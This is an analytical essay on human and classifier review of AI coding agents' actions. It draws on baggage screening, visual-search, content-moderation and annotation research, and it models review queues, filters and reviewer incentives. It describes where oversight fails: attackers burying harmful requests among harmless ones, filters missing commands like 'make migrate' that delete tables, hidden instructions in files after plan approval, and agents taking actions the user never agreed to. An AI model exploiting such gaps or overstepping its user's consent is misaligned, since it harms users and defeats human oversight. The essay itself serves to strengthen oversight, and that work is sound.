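A screener's score on a handful of planted threats is mostly luck. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the differences between people's scores reflect real differences in skill. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. A screener had to see roughly 100 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 planted threats on average.

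The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes with the number of items. If r is the current reliability and the new test is k times as long, then:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

If 100 items give 0.7, the formula gives 0.54 for 50 items and 0.19 for ten. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a screener sees 100 planted threats in about 3,450 bags. Someone who approves agent actions for an hour a day could take months to see that many.

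Screeners' hit rates rose in later years, which left smaller differences to measure and so required more planted threats. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images in the library. The researchers advise airports to replace easy items when the average hit rate nears 90%.

Screeners' scores on planted threats predicted how well they found real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with real weapons or imitation bombs in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Hit rates were higher for planted threats than in these covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds a smaller share of real ones.

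Part of the gap may come from planted images that look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. About a third looked unrealistic. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat added inside a bag.

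Screeners might learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. Planted agent actions could have the same flaw. A reviewer could easily catch a planted command to delete a folder just by noticing that the folder doesn't exist in the project, so a high score would mean little.

Planting threats can also create false confidence. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise refuse a real attack, learn that it wasn't a test, and conclude that it was harmless. Covert tests help at airports because they keep screeners expecting threats that the software didn't create.

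The researchers also had only hit rates, because the airport's system could not separate false alarms from justified searches. Some systems can measure these separately because they show whole prepared images, including harmless ones. To measure false alarms, an organisation that tests reviewers of agent actions would need to plant harmless requests as well as threats, or have an expert label the ordinary requests.

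### Do planted threats help people find real ones?

Detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with those that hadn't, according to research that Becker and colleagues cite. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the planted threats contributed. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea in four laboratory experiments, where they called the planted items probes.

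In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A tenth of the 250 real trials had a T, and students got no feedback on the real trials. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 probes among the real trials. Each probe contained a T, and afterwards a red circle showed where it was. Students found more of the real Ts with probes than without. False alarms stayed under 2.2% in every condition. Putting 50 extra trials in a single block, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

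In the second experiment, 160 students searched for two possible targets, a T and an O. The researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. When every probe was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse was true when every probe was an O. The benefit for a target grew with its share of the probes.

The third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students. One target appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. The overall hit rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked first at shapes resembling the more common probe, but they didn't examine more of the shapes before giving up. The share of targets they missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

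In the last experiment, 43 students received feedback on the probes and 38 did not. Overall, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and the gain did not clearly depend on feedback. The researchers conclude that probes work mainly by making a target seem more common. Feedback may still help, because students without it missed about 30% of the probes and could not know that those had contained a target. Students improved somewhat on the less common probe target only with feedback.

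Becker and colleagues interpret the extra hits as better discrimination because false alarms did not rise. That is plausible, but false alarms were too rare to confirm it. If students began with a false alarm rate of 1%, simply becoming more willing to report a target could explain the whole gain in the last experiment while raising false alarms only to about 1.6%. The eye movements are better evidence that the students searched more effectively.

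They also suggest a limit on how much probes could help people review agent actions. A probe that helps people decide where to look might help a programmer find a harmful line in a 300-line edit, but it would help less with a one-line command, where there is little to search. There, a probe could help only by making the programmer read the command more carefully or be more willing to refuse it.

The failure to help with the other target matters just as much, because reviewers who see only planted commands that delete files may get no better at noticing a message that leaks customer data. An earlier experiment that Chen and Howe describe suggests that probes may not need to match the real threat exactly. When one kind of tool appeared often, people got better at finding a different, rare tool. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%.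 Nobody knows whether reviewers would treat a deletion and a data leak as two examples of "dangerous action" or as unrelated things.

### Bursts of threats raise false alarms

Other ways of making targets seem common have had clearer drawbacks. The bursts of frequent targets mentioned earlier, for example, raised false alarms as well as hits. In that 2007 experiment, which Chen and Howe describe, Wolfe and colleagues had people search 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a threat. They also inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half had a threat. Misses on the rare threats fell to the level expected when threats are common, but d′ stayed about the same.

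When Wolfe and colleagues later tried such bursts on airport screeners, the screeners' criterion loosened and their sensitivity improved. Another team found the same among specialists who look for cervical cancer. So the trade-off between hits and false alarms may be less severe for professionals, at least in tasks where rarity lowers sensitivity.

Schwark and colleagues made targets seem more common without adding any, by falsely telling people they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly reported none. Hits and false alarms both rose. An organisation that did this to its reviewers would teach them that harmless actions are dangerous.

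### Planted cases compared with a second reader

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read every X-ray, and a third person decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better used on planted cases. In their laboratory version of the usual system, two people searched each image, and 4% of images had a target. In the alternative, one person searched each real image and also saw many planted images that always had a target, so 44% of all the images they saw had one. Each person saw the same number of images under both systems and knew why the planted ones were there.

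When the targets were letters, planted cases appeared to increase hits but probably increased false alarms too. When the targets were blurred discs, which looked more like tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against recommending one. Only 14 people acted as first readers in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest advantage for either system. Planted cases also slowed the search for letters, with people spending an average of 23 seconds on an image before reporting no target, compared with 14 seconds under double reading.

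Matching the performance of two readers is only a modest achievement if a second reader adds little. In the 2007 work by Wolfe and colleagues, two people often missed the same targets. But a later study by Kunar and colleagues found that double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect, so the evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of dangerous actions, the pair will miss 16% when their mistakes are independent, but still 40% when they miss the same actions. Two programmers who trust a familiar command such as `npm run analyze` would probably both approve it. A reviewer with different knowledge, such as where the company keeps its passwords, should add more than a second programmer from the same team.

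A second reviewer can also add false alarms. If either person can stop an action, and each independently stops 5% of harmless ones, together they will stop almost 10%. A third person who settles disagreements would reduce that number, but the work would then wait for three people.

### How many planted items the experiments used

The laboratory experiments made targets far more common than any airport does.

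| Evidence | Prevalence of real targets | Prevalence including planted ones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, first experiment | 10% | 25% | More hits, no clear rise in false alarms |
| Becker and colleagues, other experiments | 20% | 40% | More hits, mainly for targets common among the probes |
| Bursts tested by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 | 2% | 16% | More hits and more false alarms |
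| Chen and Howe | 4% | 44% | Sensitivity similar to that of two readers |
| Airports | Close to 0% | 1–4% | Detection rose, but the data are secret |

If a programmer receives 1,000 prompts and almost none are dangerous, an organisation would have to add about 333 planted ones for them to make up 25% of the total. Few programmers would tolerate answering a third more prompts when all the extra ones are fake. The airport's rate of 2.9% would require only about 30, but the laboratory experiments didn't test whether so few would raise detection. The experiments also started with real targets on at least 2% of trials, whereas a coding agent's dangerous requests may be much rarer.

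## What does content moderation show about order and exposure?

Content moderators decide whether posts, comments and images break an online platform's rules. They often judge text against a written policy, and many posts are borderline, so two careful moderators can reach different verdicts. In this respect their work is closer to agent approval than baggage screening is. A company with dedicated reviewers for its agents would need a policy too, to settle questions such as when an agent may display a settings file that might contain passwords.

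Moderators' queues are very different from a programmer's queue of agent actions, though. Facebook's queues fill with posts that users have reported or software has flagged, and people get the "ambiguous content" that software can't classify reliably, according to *QUEST* (2021). Das, Dang and Lease (2020) note in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* that moderators may see one borderline or unsafe item after another. Moderators therefore expect violations far more than programmers, who expect almost none. Moderators may also find the content distressing, which is rare for programmers reviewing shell commands.

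The University of Queensland (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each.

### Fewer labels later in a batch

The best evidence on order comes from annotators, people who label examples that developers use to train AI systems. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed the work of 908 Americans who each labelled one batch of 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. The annotators judged whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. About 15 people labelled each tweet, giving 44,550 pairs of judgements.

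People were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive the later it appeared in its batch. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The order was random, so later tweets should have been no milder on average.

These changes are small. People labelled about 30% of tweets hateful and 56% offensive, so both rates fell by less than a tenth over a batch. The rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands fell by more than two thirds over a session. But targets were common in the tweet study, and Beck and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so people may have missed more hate speech later on or stopped objecting to harmless tweets.

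Even the small effect on hate speech is less certain than it looks. The 15 people who labelled each batch saw its tweets in the same order, and there were only 60 batches, so only 60 different tweets came fiftieth. If the nastier tweets in a batch came early by chance, all 15 people's labels would show a decline. The published margins of error are the size they would be if every label were independent. If two people's labels for the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the margins should be about 2.3 times as wide. Chance could then explain the fall in hate speech labels, though probably not the fall in offensive language labels. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in the randomisation could have produced the slopes.

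The fixed order also prevented a proper test for contrast, because each tweet always followed the same other tweet. If people judged a tweet leniently, the previous one might have made it look mild, or it might have been mild anyway.

Beck and colleagues lean towards burden as the explanation, meaning that people became tired or bored and took less care. They tested five layouts. One asked both questions on a single screen, two asked them on successive screens, and two had people go through the whole batch for one question and then again for the other. If earlier items had influenced later judgements, the decline should have varied with the layout in some understandable way, but it didn't. The burden was the same in every layout because people always made two judgements on each of 50 tweets.

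The layouts with two passes provide a rough check on this, because people had already judged 50 tweets when the second pass began. The fitted lines put the initial share of tweets labelled hateful at 34% when that question came first and 35% when it came second. For offensive language, the shares were about 60% and 55%. If fatigue had simply built up, both shares should have been lower in the second pass, but only the one for offensive language was. A new question may have partly restored people's attention, as a change of task sometimes does in vigilance experiments.

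### Labels that follow the mood of earlier items

A run of items with the same mood can pull the next judgement towards that mood. Psychologists call this affective priming, a kind of assimilation effect. Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019), in *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, looked for it in people who rated faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The researchers used software to blend photographs of posed expressions, so they knew how happy or unhappy each face was meant to be.

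In the most controlled experiment, people rated a neutral face after seeing two, three or four happy faces, or the same number of sad or angry ones.

| Faces shown first | Neutral faces rated happier after happy faces | Neutral faces rated happier after sad or angry faces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 43% |
| 4 | 58% | 38% |

Most differences were in the direction of priming, but the effect was weak. With about ten ratings of each face in each condition, no single face showed a reliable difference. Longer runs did not clearly influence ratings more than shorter ones did.

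Some faces consistently showed the opposite effect and looked unhappier after happy faces. Shen and colleagues suggest that contrast may have been stronger than priming for these faces, much as a grave crime can make the next one look mild. If the direction of the effect depends on the item, an average across many items could hide sizeable effects on some of them.

Each rating also correlated weakly (0.06 to 0.13) with the person's previous one. Part of that correlation may have come from some people rating every face as a bit happier than others did.

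In an earlier experiment, the researchers shuffled two sets of faces into five orders each. A neutral face's rating was significantly correlated with the number of happy or unhappy faces just before it in only four of the ten orders. If everyone sees the same random order, that order can therefore introduce its own bias.

### Weeks and months of labelling

Three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, agreed with each other less and less over about two months. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

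The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The researchers consider this a sign of labelling on autopilot, but run length also depends on the mix of labels. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run of 1.5, and two give 2.0. If positive tweets became scarcer, runs would have grown even with careful labelling.

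Haste doesn't explain the falling agreement well. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Agreement was closely related to timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. But students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been sitting together and could have discussed it. Coursework and tests also spread out the later batches, so Abdulmumin and colleagues can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of weeks of repetition.

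A much larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), examined nine million annotations by online workers and found almost no change over time. In the task most like approval, workers accepted or rejected question-and-answer pairs about pictures. Among the 177 who completed at least 100 sets of 50 pairs, agreement with the majority verdict was 88.1% at the start and 89.0% at the end.

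That stability may be weak evidence about misses, because roughly 88% of the pairs were correct by the same standard, and a worker who accepted every pair without reading it would have scored about as well. Hata and colleagues also measured each person's progress over their whole time on the task, which could hide a decline within each sitting if people recovered between sittings. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, whereas a moderator has to finish a shift.

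Workers can put in less effort as they go on, even during a short task. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes people who used a search engine to check whether statements were true. They spent considerably more time on the first statements than on the last, and made fewer searches as the task progressed. Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but so could practice.

### The missing evidence on moderators' shifts

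No published study seems to track how accurate working moderators are from the start of a shift to the end. Researchers writing in NRI Affairs say there isn't much data on whether moderators' working conditions affect their decisions. They also report that platforms expect at least 95% accuracy. A company that enforces such a target has to check some decisions, so it probably holds records that could help show whether accuracy changes over a shift.

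Those records would be hard to interpret because moderators don't see posts in random order. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system at Meta that ranks each queue by how severe a post is likely to be, how many people are likely to see it and how long it will take to review. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) explains that Reddit's volunteer moderators can sort and filter their own queues. If a moderator removed fewer posts late in a shift, they might be tired, or the worst posts might already be gone. Companies could tell these explanations apart by showing some posts at random times or by planting posts with known answers.

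### Repeated exposure to hate speech

Frequent exposure to hate speech seems to dull people's reactions to it, which researchers call desensitisation. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two national surveys, with 1,007 and 682 people, and an experiment with 76. In the first survey, according to The Journalist's Resource, Polish adults rated how offensive they found six examples of verbal abuse and reported how often they encountered hate speech. Those who encountered it more often were less upset by the examples.

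A survey alone can't show that exposure caused the difference, since people who are hard to offend may spend more time where hate speech is common. The experiment is better suited to showing a cause, but it was small.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart. Anti-Muslim hate speech seemed more normal to frequent users of social media than to people who got their news from traditional media. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a systematic review, cites evidence that bystanders who often encounter hate online intervene less. Deciding whether to intervene is closer to a moderator's decision than rating offensiveness is, but bystanders have no duty to act and no policy to apply.

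Similarly, many moderators told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that they had become numb to disturbing images once the initial horror wore off. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes this numbness as a natural adaptation that can help moderators cope. Numbness doesn't necessarily make them worse at the job, because a moderator can recognise that a post breaks a rule without being upset by it.

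Repetition can also change what moderators believe. TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* reports an experiment in which false claims seemed more accurate to professional moderators who had seen them before. Encouraging moderators to think about accuracy when they first saw the claims reduced the effect. TaskUs is an outsourcing company whose researchers took part in the study.

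Agent actions seldom horrify their reviewers, so this numbness may not matter much here. Familiarity may matter more. A programmer who has approved `rm -rf` hundreds of times to clear build folders might stop finding it alarming, and then fail to react when it would delete a folder of original work.

### Blurring and greyscale

Some platforms let moderators blur disturbing images or view them in greyscale. The evidence that this protects moderators is mixed. In a 2019 test by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, Google moderators worked with unaltered images for two weeks and then with altered ones for two weeks. Greyscale increased their positive mood and blurring reduced it, but neither changed their negative mood. Das and colleagues report that the moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively in greyscale, but that blurring irritated them.

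Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of mock moderators in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* and found no benefit from blurring images or showing them in greyscale. In the first, they randomly gave 309 people ordinary, blurred or greyscale versions of the same 32 images. In the second, 365 people chose a format. Anxiety rose and mood worsened by about the same amount with every format, and altered images caused about as many unwanted memories as ordinary ones. People with blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

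When people had a choice, 70% kept the ordinary images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Their concern was reasonable, at least for heavy blurring. Das and colleagues asked online workers to sort images into categories such as safe, sexual or violent. A medium blur that workers couldn't remove lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and a strong one by 26.9 points. When workers could clear the strong blur themselves, for example by moving the mouse over part of the image, their accuracy did not differ reliably from their accuracy with ordinary images. Workers also felt less emotionally exhausted with the mouse-over version.

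In the studies by Lewitzka and colleagues, people in every group recognised more than 13 of 14 clear violations on average. We can't tell from this whether blurring harms accuracy, because the researchers chose images that people could still make out when blurred and excluded anyone who misjudged more than three of the 14.

Text is harder to blur because the harm is in its meaning. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried hiding the group a comment attacked and replacing offensive phrases with milder ones. They divided 80 people into four equal groups. Each person decided whether to delete or keep each of 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rates.

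| Display | Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 18.1 |
| Phrases softened | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 25.2 |

None of the changes reduced fatigue or improved mood. All three made hateful comments seem less severe, but hit rates did not differ reliably between groups. The last group had more hits but also more false alarms. By the signal detection formulas, its d′ (sensitivity) was about 1.7, compared with 2.1 for the original text, and its c (response bias) was 0.29, compared with 0.72. People in that group were apparently more willing to delete comments but no better at telling which ones were hateful.

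An action can therefore seem milder without a reviewer becoming more likely to approve it. But Park and colleagues told participants that the software softened phrases, and it underlined those phrases. A programmer gets no such warning when an agent describes a dangerous command in mild terms, such as "clean up old branches".

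## How many agent actions should reach a person?

An organisation can send every agent action to a person, or let software approve the routine ones and pass on the rest. If it sends everything, no action goes unseen, but the person has to find rare dangers in a very long queue. Agents can also act faster than anyone can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. A filter gives the person fewer actions and more time for each, but nobody looks at a dangerous action that the filter approves.

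### A model of a tiring reviewer

In June 2026 the independent researcher Emre Turan modelled this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a person. The person catches every danger in the first C actions they review. After that, their chance of catching a danger, r, falls with each review until it reaches a floor:

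r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. If C is 25, the person catches every danger up to the 25th action, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. With C at 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 80 of the 125 actions (64%) to the person. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (42%) still got through. When the guard sent all 125, only the person could miss a dangerous action, and about 47 (57%) got through.

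In this model, the first 65 reviews are together as effective as about 49 perfect ones, and each later review is only a fifth as effective as a perfect one. Harmless actions do damage when they arrive before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's best attention, so adding one to the end of the queue makes no difference. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

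Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people. If reliability falls this steeply, full review would be expected to do worse. Real reviewers have differed from the curve in both directions. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, below the model's floor of 20%. The English breast-screening readers found cancers at a steady rate through 200 consecutive cases, long after the model's reviewer would have reached that floor.

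The 125 actions are also unusual, because Turan chose many of them to be hard to judge and two thirds count as dangerous. The majority verdict of three reviewers simulated by a language model matched his label only 74% of the time. In ordinary use nearly all actions are harmless, so a guard can safely remove far more of them. Turan's model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, which is another reason to keep harmless actions out of the queue.

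Some evidence beyond the simulation supports filtering. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which sending selected cases to people raised the hit rate by about 15 percent compared with reviewing everything, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It cautions that the gain might not hold at a different false alarm rate.

### Filtering 10,000 actions

Anthropic's published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code can show how a filter affects a person's review queue. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking. If the check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and may clear it. Anthropic tested both steps on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the excessive actions. The full classifier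 flagged 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the excessive actions.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviews whatever the filter flags. At those error rates, the average results would be:

| | No filter | Quick check only | Full classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the person sees | 10,000 | 858 | 48 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
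| Prevalence in the person's queue | 0.1% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions nobody sees | 0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The full classifier cuts the queue by more than 99% and raises the prevalence about 170-fold. Based on research on rare targets, we expect the reviewer to read further before giving up and to become more willing to refuse.

The filter removes 17% of the dangerous actions before the reviewer sees them, so it helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the rest. A reviewer who would have stopped half of the dangerous actions in the full queue must stop more than 60% of those in the short one to do better overall. Even a perfect reviewer can't stop more than 83% of the total, so someone who would stop 90% without a filter would do worse with one. With the quick check alone, the reviewer's hit rate has to rise by only about 7%, but the queue is 18 times as long.

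The remaining actions are also harder to judge. A filter easily removes `npm test` and may keep `rm -rf dist/`, which is harmless but resembles a dangerous command. The reviewer's sensitivity would therefore be lower on the filtered queue than on the full one, even if they judged each action the same way.

A person may not need to review the 48 flagged actions at all. If the software blocked them automatically, it would stop all 8.3 dangerous ones. A reviewer could approve the 40 harmless actions, but couldn't stop any more dangerous ones and might let some through. In Claude Code, wrongly blocking an action usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. Human review is more useful after the quick check, which flags about 850 harmless actions.

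A company could instead have the software block those 48 and send the person only the actions that the quick check flagged and the full classifier then cleared. The person would review about 810 actions, one of them dangerous. The prevalence would be 0.13%, hardly higher than in the unfiltered queue, because the software would already have blocked the dangerous actions it could recognise. This estimate is rough, since it depends on only about five of the 52 test actions.

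A person with a good filter doesn't necessarily do better than the filter alone. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Alex Moehring and colleagues' study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI tool outperformed about three quarters of them, yet those who could see its predictions did no better on average than those who couldn't. The radiologists who saw the predictions gave them too little weight and overlooked that they were often based on the same information the radiologists had.

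### Dangers that never reach the person

A filter that reads only the text of a command can miss harm in the code that the command runs. In one test in *Shall We Approve?*, a user asked an agent to update a database with `make migrate`. The command updated the database but also deleted three tables. Claude Code's classifier allowed the command, so a person who saw only flagged actions would have had no chance to stop it.

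Making the filter stricter would help, but it would also block many more harmless commands. CAPER, the approver in that study, rarely blocks harmless commands because it checks the effects of a trial run in an isolated copy of the workspace. When it had to predict the effects from the command and the files the command referred to, it blocked the command in 62% of the safe tasks. Harm occurred in 4% of the dangerous tasks with predictions and 8% with trial runs, a small difference on 102 tasks. If every blocked command went to a person, trial runs would spare that person most of the harmless requests with little or no loss of safety.

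The classifier also misses dangers that the agent's user could easily have recognised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. A filter could refer any clearly dangerous action to the user if they have not named it.

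### How Claude Code returns decisions to the user

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to review agent actions, and doesn't normally send flagged actions to a person. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without this check, partly because programmers can review and undo edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another approach.

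Auto mode returns the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but the total keeps growing through the session. Users can't change either limit. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. An unattended run usually has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

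The user therefore takes over just after a run of blocked actions, when the next request is much more likely than usual to need refusing. If false blocks were independent and occurred at the 0.4% rate, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. But blocks tend to cluster, because an agent that is blocked may try a similar approach. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The user has to work out whether the agent keeps overstepping or the classifier keeps blocking harmless actions.

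These prompts are rare, so users have little chance to get used to them. But the user may not have been following the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Someone who comes back to a stalled task has a reason to approve quickly, and a single approval turns automatic review back on. The blocked actions could make the user more alert, or make the next request look mild by comparison. Anthropic hasn't published how users answer these prompts.

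Some teams decide which actions a person must see. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He now uses auto mode but checks each of his agent's reviews of colleagues' code before it goes out. At the healthcare technology company Garner Health, a manager blocked auto mode from approving messages to other people. An engineer at the business software company Gusto checks every action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, which serves real customers.

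Vorwerck collected these accounts for Anthropic's own blog, so they show what some satisfied customers do, not how well it works. In each account, people chose which actions to review mainly by what those actions could affect. Claude Code supports this with "ask rules", which force a prompt for particular commands, such as `git push`, even in auto mode.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

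A person can also review an agent's plan before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out in auto mode, approve it but check each edit by hand, send it back with comments, or rewrite it themselves.

Reviewing one plan per task reduces the number of decisions without relying on a filter to choose them. If each task takes 50 actions, the 10,000 actions in the example become 200 plans. If the ten dangerous actions all belong to different tasks, 5% of the plans lead to one. The user also gets to judge whether the agent has understood the request, which is something they know well.

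Plan approval can catch a wrong goal or a bad approach, but it is a poor way to catch a wrong detail, because a plan contains only what the agent expects to do. `make migrate` would look just as ordinary in a plan as in a prompt. The agent may also read a file with hidden instructions after the user has approved the plan. In the invoice example, the programmer would probably have accepted a plan that ended with "clean up old branches". The name of the colleague's branch appeared only when the agent proposed the command to delete it.

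An approved plan might weaken later checks. Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treats a loosely related approval as consent to a dangerous action. A vague line in an approved plan could cause the same error, though nobody seems to have tested this. An organisation that uses plan approval would still need a separate check on steps that the agent can't undo.

### The cost of paying for vigilance

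A company that employs dedicated reviewers has to motivate them to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, showed that motivating reviewers can cost more as AI improves. When errors are rare, careful checking seldom changes the result, so reviewers need a large reward to make it worthwhile. Bastani and Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox", according to Knowledge at Wharton.

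*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to more payment schemes. In the paper's model, the company can check whether a worker's final answers are right but can't see how much effort the worker made. If a share p of an agent's actions is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right on a share 1 − p of the actions, which is nearly all of them when p is small.

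In a simple version, the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. They catch a share e of the dangers, never refuse a harmless action, and bear a cost of e²/2 dollars per action in time and concentration. If the company pays R dollars for each correct decision, the reviewer's expected gain per action is:

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of Rp and the cost of that effort at a rate of e. The reviewer does best when these rates are equal, so the company must set R = e/p. Suppose the company wants the reviewer to catch half of the dangers, which takes 12.5 cents' worth of effort per action.

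| Share of actions that are dangerous | Pay needed per correct decision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $5 |
| 1 in 100 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 |

Nearly all of this money pays for decisions that would have been correct anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Other schemes, such as a large bonus for a perfect record, might slow this growth, but any payment that depends only on accuracy still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

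Filtering reduces this cost because it raises the prevalence in the reviewer's queue. With the full classifier, prevalence is 17%, the required pay falls from $500 to about $3 per correct decision, and the reviewer makes 48 decisions instead of 10,000. Similarly, Knowledge at Wharton advises companies to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know where to look.

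The proof assumes that the company can't fine reviewers and pays them only for correct decisions. It doesn't cover a bonus for each real danger caught. In the example with one danger in 1,000 actions, a $500 bonus per catch would produce the same effort and cost the company only 25 cents per action on average, because it would pay the bonus about once in 2,000 actions. But reviewers might wait weeks for a bonus. The company would also have to verify each catch, or reviewers could earn more by refusing everything.

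Yin and colleagues instead propose bonuses for catching planted errors. If 3% of the actions were planted errors, a bonus of about $17 per catch would produce the same effort no matter how rare real dangers were. It would also cost 25 cents per action. The incentive works only if reviewers can't tell planted actions from real ones.

In the theory, reviewers weigh only effort against money. But many professionals also care about doing their job well, and breast-screening readers found rare cancers throughout long sessions. Programmers who review their own agents aren't paid per decision, and their reward for checking is the damage they avoid.

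### Keeping people in charge of high-stakes actions

Anthropic promotes auto mode as safer than typical manual approval, but it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. *Shall We Approve?* also recommends that people review high-stakes actions, even when its own approver is in use.

The filtering example shows that whether human review is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The full classifier approves 9,952 of the 10,000 actions, including 1.7 dangerous ones, or about one in 5,900. If a person spent 20 seconds on each approved action and caught half of the dangerous ones, they would need about 65 hours to stop one. That time would be well spent to save a customer database, but not to save a colleague's 40-hour week of work on a branch. An inattentive reviewer would need much longer. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous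 commands that the classifier had allowed, and at that rate each catch would take about 650 hours.

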